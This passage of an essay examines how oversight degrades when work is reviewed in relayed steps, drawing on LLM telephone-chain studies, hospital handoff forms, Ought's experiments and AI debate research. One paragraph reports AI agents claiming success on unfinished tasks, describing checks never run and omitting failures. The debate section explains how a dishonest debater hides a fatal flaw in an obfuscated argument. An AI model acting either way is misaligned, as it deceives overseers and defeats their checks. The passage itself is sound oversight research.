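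Researchers have since repeated this with language models, which can refer to the whole text as they write. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which each model received a text and produced a new one for the next. It tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were, and found that biases too small to notice in a single output could build up and move the texts towards particular end states. Those end states depended on the model, the instructions and the original text. A drift towards positive wording would be especially bad for oversight, since "passed most tests" could gradually become "works well".

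How quickly the content changes depends heavily on the task. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used repeated translation and found that distortion generally grew with the length of the chain and with the number of languages or models in it. Stricter instructions and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, reduced the distortion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which rumours had stayed fairly accurate along a chain of 15 agents. The earlier researchers had told the agents to be accurate, and without that instruction the meaning drifted significantly faster. The paper treats the instruction as a flaw in the original experiment, but the result is useful to anyone designing a relay, because telling reviewers to be accurate is easy.

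Even a low rate of distortion adds up over a long relay. If each rewriting changed the meaning of 2% of the statements, about 18% would have changed after ten rewritings. Copying important statements word for word avoids this, but it also preserves any mistake the first writer made. These experiments measure only transmission, since none of the models had to act or make a judgment based on the text it received.

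*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. Each person in a chain saw the previous person's last designs, and in some chains also read that person's theory of how the wheel worked. The wheels got faster along the chains, but passing on theories brought no noticeable further improvement. Most theories dealt with only one of the two physical effects that mattered, and people who inherited one explored a narrower range of designs and were less likely to understand the other effect. This was a practical task that gave people a clear result after each attempt, whereas a reviewer who inherits a theory of what an agent was doing may get no such feedback.

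### Writers with a stake in the outcome

The note-writers discussed so far had no reason to mislead anyone, but people who document their own work often have one. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, asked 152 audit managers and 342 seniors about a hypothetical auditor who was running out of time. Such an auditor can record fewer hours than she worked, or sign off a step she hasn't finished. The answers suggested that auditors might underreport their hours in more than 67% of cases where a job ran over budget. Auditors with a history of exceeding their budgets seemed more likely to underreport, but not more likely to sign off early. Underreporting is less serious than signing off early, but it leaves next year's team with an unrealistic budget.

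A stake in the outcome can also make people disclose more. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, most of 67 accounting students reported a doubtful item whatever their superior preferred. They seem to have cared about the quality of the audit, but they also wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision, which they could pass to someone else by reporting the item. Because this was an experiment with students, they did not risk their jobs by reporting it.

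AI agents that report on their own work raise the same concern. Developers and outside testers have seen agents claim success on unfinished tasks, describe checks they never ran, and leave failed attempts out of their final summaries. An agent may have learned to do this without any wish to deceive, if its training rewarded reports that looked successful. Such omissions are worse for oversight than accidental ones because they remove the facts a reviewer needs, and a second report from the same agent may repeat them. A separate reviewer like Ines has less reason to hide the agent's failures in her note, though she may still want her own review to look thorough.

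### Fresh eyes

The Basel trial only partly supports an argument that defenders of decomposed oversight could make, that a fresh reviewer is the best remedy for a predecessor's fixation. All the trial's participants were new to the patient. Those who heard no diagnosis did very well, but those who heard the family doctor's wrong diagnosis often repeated it, despite having more time. In Ought's programming relays, one bug survived 41 players, even though each of them came to the program fresh.

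A fresh reviewer therefore seems to help mainly when she doesn't inherit the old verdict, or has the evidence and experience to challenge it, as the senior auditors did. One way to get this benefit is to have each reviewer write down her own view before reading the previous one. Ines could also tell Ruth about the 24-hour limit, the failed attempt and the doubt about the tests, and leave out "The change is safe". That would help, but Ines would still be choosing and arranging those facts after making up her mind, and the arrangement alone swayed Ricchiute's partners.

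The size of the benefit is unclear because none of these studies compared a fresh reviewer with the original reviewer taking a second look. The German anaesthesia trial made a similar comparison for giving care rather than reviewing it and found no clear difference, but the new anaesthetist could see the patient.

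## What fixed handoff forms improve and what they leave unchanged

Ines chose what to put in her note after she had made up her mind. A *structured note* follows a list of fields that was fixed before anyone read the record. Hospitals promote such forms because doctors who hand over patients without one leave out so much. Nearly all the research measures how well people hand over ongoing work, not how well they judge work that someone else has finished.

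### The fields of I-PASS

The most widely used hospital form is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists what belongs in each field. Here is how a day doctor might hand over the care of Maya, an invented seven-year-old with asthma.

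| Field | Entry for Maya | Loss it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher | The night doctor doesn't know which patients to worry about |
| Patient summary | Admitted yesterday with a severe asthma attack. Off oxygen since noon. Inhaler every three hours. We tried every four hours this afternoon and the wheezing came back. | Missing history, including reasons and failed attempts |
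| Action list | Night doctor to examine her at 10 p.m. | Unfinished tasks that nobody takes over |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | She may tire overnight. If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call intensive care. | Dangers that the day doctor foresaw and the night doctor would not |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The night doctor says she will see Maya at ten and keep the inhaler at every three hours. | Misunderstandings that neither doctor has noticed |

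The severity field can be set to stable, watcher or unstable. A watcher is a patient who might get worse. A doctor can use the word without being able to say what worries her, so it can pass on a little tacit knowledge. With a field like this, Ines could have marked the agent's handling of time as something to watch, and Ruth might then have read the timetable more carefully than the other settings. But people have to be willing to use the label. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that orthopaedic staff in two Boston trauma centres called only 1.6% of their patients watchers, and describes this as probably too few.

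The contingency field helps only with dangers that the writer foresees. A field for known limits would have been easier for Ines to fill in, because she could have copied the bank's 24-hour limit into it without guessing why anybody would need it. I-PASS has no such field, though people who design forms for reviewers or AI agents could easily add one. I-PASS also has no field for the writer's certainty or evidence, so a writer could put "The change is safe" in the summary without giving either.

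In the synthesis, the receiver reads back the main points and asks questions. Air crews and nuclear plant operators routinely read back critical messages. Reading back gives the sender evidence that the receiver has understood, which a written note does not provide, according to Clark and Brennan. It catches distortions better than omissions, because the receiver can only repeat what she has heard. Ruth could have repeated all four of Ines's sentences correctly without learning about the time limit, though her questions might have revealed it.

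SBAR is a shorter form, whose letters stand for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Handover patterns* (Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues, 2012) points out that its designers intended it for nurses briefing doctors on an obstetrics unit, not for handoffs. A nurse might ring the night doctor and say that Maya is breathing faster (situation), that she came in yesterday with asthma (background), that she seems to be tiring (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). The situation and background should tell the doctor what is happening and why it matters. The assessment keeps the nurse's conclusion separate from the facts behind it, which makes uncertainty absorption easier to spot. The recommendation makes clear that the nurse wants the doctor to come, which the doctor might otherwise miss. SBAR has no field for what might happen later, so it suits a call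 about one decision better than a handoff for a whole night, when nobody knows which questions will come up.

### Nine hospitals before and after

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that train paediatricians in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched charts, orders and incident reports, and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

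| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while spoken handoffs took about as long as before. Unpreventable harm (last row) did not fall by a similar proportion, which suggests that the improvement was not just a result of nurses searching less thoroughly in the second period.

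Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, while medication errors, which made up almost half of the total at the start, barely changed. Although the doctors were continuing each other's work and not reviewing it, a diagnosis is a judgement that depends on context, so the drop in diagnostic errors is more encouraging for oversight than a drop in wrong doses would have been.

But every hospital adopted the programme, so the study had no comparison group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, though handoffs improved at the other three too. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. They may have had the most room to improve, or something else may have changed there.

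### Separating the form from the training

Besides introducing the form, the nine hospitals gave trainees a two-hour workshop on teamwork and communication, a one-hour role-play to practise handoffs and access to a computer course. Senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a publicity campaign with posters. The training, and knowing that a supervisor could be watching, might have improved handoffs even without the form. No hospital used the form or the training alone, so nobody can tell from this study how much of the benefit came from the form.

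A hospital in Atlanta tried the form without most of the rest of the program. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff used the written form 45% of the time and gave it up when the pilot ended. In interviews, they complained that they had to fill it in for every patient, including stable ones, and that much of the information was already in the chart. Some suspected that the night staff never read it. One described "doing a ton of work with very little to no improvement in handoff". Many preferred the hospital's chat system, partly because it let the other person reply. The interviews covered only 13 people and the researchers didn't measure harm to patients, but the pilot suggests that staff can easily stop using a form if nobody trains them to use it or checks that they do.

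The content of the training also matters. *A Randomized Cohort Controlled Trial to Compare Intern Sign-Out Training Interventions* (2017) randomly assigned four groups of first-year trainees to different methods. One group learned I-PASS, and its handoffs improved most in the information they conveyed about patients. A second group received a policy on who was accountable for which task, and improved most on that. A third worked out its own improvements and did best on personal responsibility, while a fourth heard a lecture and hardly changed. The form, or at least an hour's training in it, seems to help people convey information, but it did less for task accountability and personal responsibility. Because each method went to only one group, some of the differences may have come from the groups themselves.

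In a more rigorous test of the full programme, six children's intensive care units in Argentina switched to I-PASS in random order in 2018 and 2019, with workshops, simulations and feedback. Staff included more of the required items in their handoffs, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the programme. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so a benefit as large as the one in the nine hospitals is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so they may already have been catching most of what a poor handoff left out.

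*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes a much better result in 32 hospitals, where trainees reported 47% fewer harms from poor handoffs after the programme began. This evidence is weaker than it may seem from the number of hospitals, because the trainees were reporting from memory and knew that their hospital had adopted a new method. About four in ten did not answer the survey. Trainees who had just spent months improving handoffs may also have been less likely to blame a handoff for harm. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

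### Fuller notes

There is much less doubt that forms make notes fuller. In the 32 hospitals, the share of written handoffs that usually or always included all the key items rose from 10% to 74%. *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* (Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona, 2023) compared recordings of spoken handoffs on a children's ward in Brazil before and after a training session of three and a half hours. The share with a to-do list rose from 31% to 81%, and the share with a contingency plan from 16% to 73%. The doctors spent only about two seconds longer on each patient, partly because they cut interruptions and unrelated talk from 18% of the recorded time to under 3%.

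The synthesis did not become more common in Brazil. Soares and colleagues believe the doctors thought repeating what they had just heard was a waste of time. Syntheses can improve, though. The share of good ones in the 32 hospitals rose from 31% to 83%, but those hospitals had outside coaches for many months. In Boston, orthopaedic staff became less likely to fill in the contingency field over time. Both fields take more thought than copying a fact from the chart, so it is understandable that busy people would neglect them.

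The Boston study also shows that the completeness of a note may be a poor guide to its effects. Stenquist and colleagues examined 705 written handoffs for nine items, and after 18 months eight of them had become significantly more common. Yet rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted afterwards. The sample may be too small to detect a modest benefit, and patients can return to hospital for many reasons unrelated to a handoff.

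Most of these studies also measure only whether a field is filled in. Stenquist and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure accuracy, so a note with a mistake in every field could earn full marks. In the nine-hospital study, a statement that the doctor expected no problems counted as a contingency plan. A form could lead doctors to fill in every contingency field without improving their foresight, which was poor at Yale.

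The closest evidence on how forms affect judgement comes from auditing, and it suggests that they can do harm. The most lenient audit judgements were associated with the component-by-component memos, which were in effect forms. A reviewer's form with twenty fields, nineteen of them about things that went well, might also lead to more lenient judgements.

### What listeners remember

Ambulance crews usually hand over by speaking to hospital staff who are already busy with the patient. Talbot and Bleetman, in *Retention of information by emergency department staff at ambulance handover*, tested a form called DeMIST, which gave crews a fixed order for what they said. Staff accurately retained 56.6% of what crews told them before the form was introduced and 49.2% with it. These are shares of what the crews said, so the result might look worse than it was if the form led them to say more. Still,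 it gives no sign that a fixed order helped staff remember better.

The result was more favourable in a German children's emergency department. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department Staff* (Bietke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the COPTER-PED trial, which used a form related to SBAR. The researchers introduced, withdrew and then brought back posters and spoken reminders, but gave the rescue crews no formal training. Across 107 handovers, the number of key facts that crews passed on rose from 6.7 at the start to 8.15 at the end. Fifteen minutes after a handover, doctors remembered 16% more key facts and nurses about 10% more.

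This is the closest to a test of a form by itself, and it suggests that prompting people is enough to make them convey more information. But adherence to the form was only about 50%, and stricter adherence made no significant difference to what staff remembered. Bietke and colleagues conclude that a form may work better as a flexible guide than as a checklist. That seems plausible, but with so few handovers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from following the form closely. The doctors' memory scores are also hard to interpret. Even at the start, the doctors could name 7.6 key facts on average, more than the crews had passed on, so they had probably learned some from the child or the parents.

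Both experiments tested memory for speech. A reviewer can reread a written note, so forgetting matters less in written handoffs than whether the note contains the right facts.

### Piper Alpha and industrial shift handover

Oil platforms and chemical plants also run around the clock, and a fact left out of a handoff there can kill many people at once. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, and killed 167 people. During the day, the crew had shut down one of two pumps for maintenance, and contractors had removed a safety valve connected to it and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and tried to start the first pump. Flammable vapour escaped and exploded.

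Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. He found that the night shift didn't know about the valve because of failures in communication at the shift handover and in the platform's permit-to-work system. A permit to work is itself a fixed form, which authorises a job and records the state of the equipment. The pump and the valve had separate permits that didn't refer to each other, so an operator could look up the pump and learn nothing about the valve. Ruth had a similar problem, because nobody had connected the timetable with the bank's time limit, although both were written down.

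The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises companies to hold handovers face to face, using both speech and writing. It says that handovers should be given as much time as they need and that both people should share responsibility for them. It also recommends extra care when maintenance continues from one shift to the next, when someone has overridden a safety system, or when an experienced worker hands over to an inexperienced one.

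The regulator also advises companies to work out what information incoming staff need. This is a sensible way to design a form, and hospitals could do it quite cheaply. The night-time questions that the Yale doctors recorded would be a good starting point for choosing a note's fields. The regulator's advice is based more on accident investigations and expert opinion than on experiments, so it is hard to say how many accidents it prevents.

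### The dispute over standard forms

Some researchers think that forms rest on a mistaken idea of what a handoff is. Michael Cohen and Brian Hilligoss, who reviewed the research on hospital handoffs, argue that the outgoing doctor and her colleague build an understanding of the patient together, through questions, corrections and guesses, rather than one simply sending it to the other. They add that some of this understanding may be new to both.

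Wilson, Randell and colleagues (2009) reached a related view in *Reconceptualising Clinical Handover*, after 660 hours of observation in British hospitals. They object to treating a handover as a single moment when one person gives another a minimum set of facts. In practice, staff read the notes beforehand and talk before and after the meeting. In one example, an outgoing nurse said that a patient needed a repeat heart scan. The incoming nurse disagreed because she had already read the medical notes. They checked the record together and found that the incoming nurse was right. If the outgoing nurse had filled in a form and gone home, the next shift might have arranged an unnecessary scan.

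Experienced doctors don't talk in the order that forms prescribe. Ilan and colleagues, who included Cohen, recorded ten senior intensive care doctors in Canada and analysed how they handed over 40 patients. The doctors moved back and forth between background and assessment several times for each patient, and in 22 of the 40 cases they gave no recommendation. The incoming doctors asked roughly four questions per patient, and in only two cases did they ask none. The study's coders also had trouble applying SBAR's categories, with one classing 5% of the words as "situation" and the other 26%.

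However, this way of handing over isn't necessarily good just because senior doctors use it. The researchers didn't measure whether anything important was missing, and in Geneva, supervisors with years more experience left out as much as trainees did. Standard forms can also include conversation. I-PASS, for example, requires the receiver to summarise and ask questions. AHRQ says a standard script can be easier for senders to prepare and for receivers to process. People can still talk freely after covering the fields, and they are less likely to forget something basic.

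Some defenders go further and argue that randomised trials are a poor way to judge a programme that changes how a whole hospital works. Hospitals differ, many other things change at the same time, and staff may improve their handoffs before their turn to adopt the form. These difficulties are real and may explain part of the disappointing result in Argentina. But they affect the favourable before-and-after studies at least as much, and people could defend almost any popular programme by discounting only the unfavourable trials.

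On decomposed oversight, the critics and defenders of fixed forms disagree less than they appear to. The critics think the conversation matters most in a handoff, and the defenders' best results come from hospitals that kept the conversation and tried to improve it. Every handoff in the nine-hospital study had a spoken part as well as a written one. Nobody has shown a comparable fall in errors from a written form alone, which is all a fresh reviewer would have if she couldn't question her predecessor. Yale's almost entirely written handoffs came closest to that situation, and the fuller notes there were not reliably more useful for answering the night doctors' questions.

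## Experiments in which people reason or judge one step at a time

Even at Yale, a night doctor who found the note inadequate could open the chart or examine the patient. People in Ought's experiments with programmers and with film reviews had far fewer ways to make up for missing information. The programming relay measured how well people performed a task. The film-review experiment, which measured how well they judged, is probably the closest anyone has come to testing decomposed oversight with human reviewers.

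### Programming in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for the relay, which used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over all three. The relay ended when a player's program produced the right answer, which the website could confirm.

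The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone, so one person might have solved at least 32 in 48 hours. That comparison makes the relay look worse than it was, because 15 of the 40 puzzles had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes of work. The gap was smaller on the puzzle Palindromic Sums, which took 100 minutes in relay, against an estimated 60 minutes for one person. On another puzzle, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong only in the eighth decimal place, but it still counted as a failure.

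The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. The puzzle concerns numbers that contain all ten digits, so the program had to track which digits it had used. One line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused, and it was still there when the last player finished. The players could tell from a wrong answer that the program had a bug, but the program had grown too large for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

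Players made the most progress when the notes named a small job they could do without understanding the whole puzzle. One player recalled a relay that needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes to write and required no other knowledge of the problem. The same player sometimes opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole turn reading. Some teams began labelling passages so that later players would know what to skip, and some players used their turns to tidy the notes. Similarly, incoming doctors in the Chicago hospital study picked up tasks far better than background facts. But a player who starts on the next job in the list has little reason to reread code that somebody else thought was finished, which may be partly why the bug lasted so long.

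Another participant gave a bleaker account to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, saying that people kept repeating one another's work until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. If the relays succeeded this way, even the four solved puzzles are weak evidence that people can divide such work.

Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone. It had not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. The volunteers averaged fewer than three turns each, so most had little chance to learn how to pass work on. The organisers also couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. Buck Shlegeris, who came up with the game, suspected that the length of a turn mattered a lot. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him and two-week turns much easier, but Ought tried only ten-minute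 turns.

### Strangers solving mysteries

Ought's players had to work out how to divide each puzzle as they solved it. In *CrowdIA*, Li, Luther and North (2018) had crowds of online workers try to solve detective mysteries using a division of labour fixed in advance. Their software takes the documents through a series of steps, each with a defined input and output. Each worker received only a "context slice", a portion of the information suited to their step. The crowds solved two mysteries and came within one step of solving a third.

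Three mysteries are too few to give a success rate, and nobody has run the two designs on the same tasks. Still, the contrast with the relay suggests that strangers do better when somebody else decides in advance what each of them should receive and pass on. The designers could plan this because they knew every task would be a mystery, but someone dividing up an agent's log may not know what kind of fault to expect.

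Fixed steps do not stop errors from spreading. *Dropping the Baton?* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019) classified the mistakes that workers made in such a pipeline and found that performance depended on the amount and quality of the material they received. *CrowdTrace* (Li, Belghith and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a tool that lets an analyst trace a conclusion back through the steps that produced it. Users in the study could find and repair faulty analysis with it. They were judging earlier work, but they were much better placed than a fresh reviewer with a single note because they could see every intermediate result. The researchers also point out that errors are hard even to define in exploratory work, because there is no correct answer to compare with.

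Language models make it easy to test reasoning done one step at a time, but many such tests don't let any context get lost between steps. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several ways of having a model solve problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic questions, reasoning through each question in one go gave 93.2% accuracy and used about 400 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Planning the steps and then carrying them out in separate calls gave 92.3% and used about 2,400 tokens, six times as many. Every step received the original question and the results of the previous steps, so the experiment measured the effect of splitting up the work without any loss of context.

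### One step of an argument about a film

In a judging experiment published in 2020, Ought picked Roger Ebert film reviews at random. One reader read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. This reader had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and then argued for it either way. In the fullest version, called depth 2, about three smaller claims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each smaller claim. A second reader added quotations that counted against each step.

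Each judge saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the full review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one of the smaller claims with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step in its tree seemed likely to be valid.

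The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, of which 1,552 concerned the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. The rest concerned two simpler versions. At depth 1, judges saw the main claim with quotations directly for and against it, and at depth 0 they saw the claim alone. People could not tell from the claims alone which were true. When they guessed, they were right for 20 of the original 51.

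The judges of a single step often disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine their answers. It sorted the judgements from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen percentile and compared it with a pass mark. The first percentile is practically the most sceptical judge's opinion, and the fiftieth is the middle opinion. In the results for depth 2, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of claims sorted correctly.

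| Percentile of judgements | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the settings in the top row, Ought accepted ten true claims and one false one, and rejected 14 true claims and 24 false ones. That is a respectable result for oversight, where accepting a false claim is usually worse than rejecting a true one. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, because they gave the highest recall with precision above 0.8. Some other settings did little better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time.

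People who saw one step each do seem to have detected some bad arguments. Nine of the 25 false claims had a very weak step, meaning one whose 25th-percentile judgement was below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, although this cut-off was also one of several that Ought could have chosen.

It is less clear that splitting the argument into more steps helped. Depth-1 trees, where one judge saw the whole short argument, gave an accuracy of 0.65 with the settings that worked best for them, and Ought did not find a significant difference between the two depths. Some depth-2 judges could also see more text, up to 400 characters of supporting claims, while a depth-1 judge saw 200 characters of quotations. The judges were also not fully separated, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree, though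 Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

The claims also favoured the method. The people who wrote them worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment and had been told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Claims that come up in real oversight would probably be harder to break into parts.

### Quotations that mislead on their own

To see why the judges went wrong, Ought looked closely at the trees under the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% pass mark. It counted nine false claims that the judges let through and twelve true claims that they rejected. (Those counts give a precision of 0.57, so they differ from the table by one tree.)

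The failure most relevant to oversight involved quotations that supported a claim when read alone but not when read with the rest of the review. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, Ought describes the pattern as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The first expression is the probability of the claim given only the quotation, and the second is its probability given the whole review as well. One tree claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists. Its quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and called it a film about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those words could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. Details in the full review, including that one of them had graduated from college, show that the reviewer meant immature adults.

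The second reader knew this but could object only by quoting up to 200 characters of the review. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could correct the misleading one. The quotation-only format was therefore partly to blame. The sentence "One of them has a college degree" would have fitted easily within the limit, and Ought proposed letting people object in their own words in future. The judge would then have to take the objector's word or check the review.

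More often, though, judges failed to notice that nothing supported some part of a claim, as happened with eight of the nine false claims that got through. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. No quotation could expose the gap, because the review never said that the reviewer did not care about the politics. Ines's note had the same kind of gap, and Ruth had no more reason to notice it than these judges did.

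Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread too thinly across the text. For example, a critic may show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. Anyone who reads both paragraphs can see the point, but each sentence alone is weak evidence. However, for eight of the twelve true claims that failed, a mistake by the person who built the tree, such as choosing an ambiguous claim, contributed substantially to the failure. Better preparation might have prevented many of those eight failures.

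### How the weakest-link rule scales

Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about whole collections of books. The rule that every step must pass makes this difficult. Suppose judges wrongly reject each sound step with probability $e$, and that mistakes on different steps are independent. A true claim with $n$ steps then fails with probability

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

| Chance of rejecting a sound step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
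|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

A depth-5 tree would have about 150 steps if each claim had as many branches as in Ought's depth-2 trees. A four-step claim fails 19% of the time. For a 100-step claim to fail no more often, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 500.

The judges in the experiment fell far short of that. At the best settings, 42% of true claims passed, with an average of 4.2 steps each. If all the steps were equally difficult and errors were independent, the judges rejected about 19% of sound steps, and a true claim with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. These estimates are rough because some of the steps in those trees really were faulty.

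Voting can reduce random mistakes. If seven judges each wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will do so only about 0.02% of the time, and a true claim with 100 steps will fail about 2% of the time. AI models have used such votes to complete a puzzle of about a million steps without an error. But voting helps only if most judges are right about most steps. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. Their average judgement was usually above 50% even for false claims, so a majority would have accepted many of them, which is why the best settings relied on the most sceptical judge. Asking seven more people about the rich kids and the brats would not help much if they all lacked the same context.

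### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Reviewers can miss a flaw in a long argument even when they have all the context they want. This problem came up in work on *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. The debaters repeatedly choose one disputed part of the argument and break it into smaller parts, until the judge has to decide only one small point. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

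Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors. He picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, since anyone who could always tell could work out the factors. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof. If the judge examines a small part of either argument, it will almost certainly look fine.

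Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could learn to distrust that trick. They were more worried by their debates about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. To build one, a debater chooses a smaller claim that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. He argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, he has probably assumed several false things that sound reasonable, and he can use them to prove nearly anything. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had reached twenty or thirty claims when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single point to side with the honest debater.

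Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. A reviewer who picks steps at random must check 500 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough that it takes many errors to make it wrong. They thought that neither kind of argument could justify many important decisions. One reason is that an expert may trust a conclusion because of long experience, and the argument she writes for a layperson can be far longer than her own reasoning and quite different from it. Ines would have had the same trouble explaining her unease about the payment log.

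This problem affects iterated amplification too, because a model may split a question into smaller ones it can't answer reliably, and nobody will notice without checking the whole tree of questions. But the evidence comes from a small number of debates, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later said the honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on several independent lines of evidence.

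### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Two later papers develop the idea that an argument should not depend on every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither debater can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob can give her claims modest probabilities, and she will have no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

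Bob can use the same tactic against a delicate but sound argument. If he gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The method therefore works only for conclusions with at least one *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change a little. It rejects other arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice when her argument is unstable, so the restriction excludes useful answers without causing the method to accept false ones. Three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

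Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculate how much checking such arguments need. In their example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a subject support some assumption, and says that two thirds of them do. If most of them in fact do not, she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she listed as supporting her, and the chance that she is wrong about it is at least

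$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

This argument has a sensitivity of 4. If Alice had claimed the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. When all $n$ steps must hold, as in Ought's experiment, the sensitivity is $n$. Under the proposed rules, Alice loses at once if her argument's sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit.

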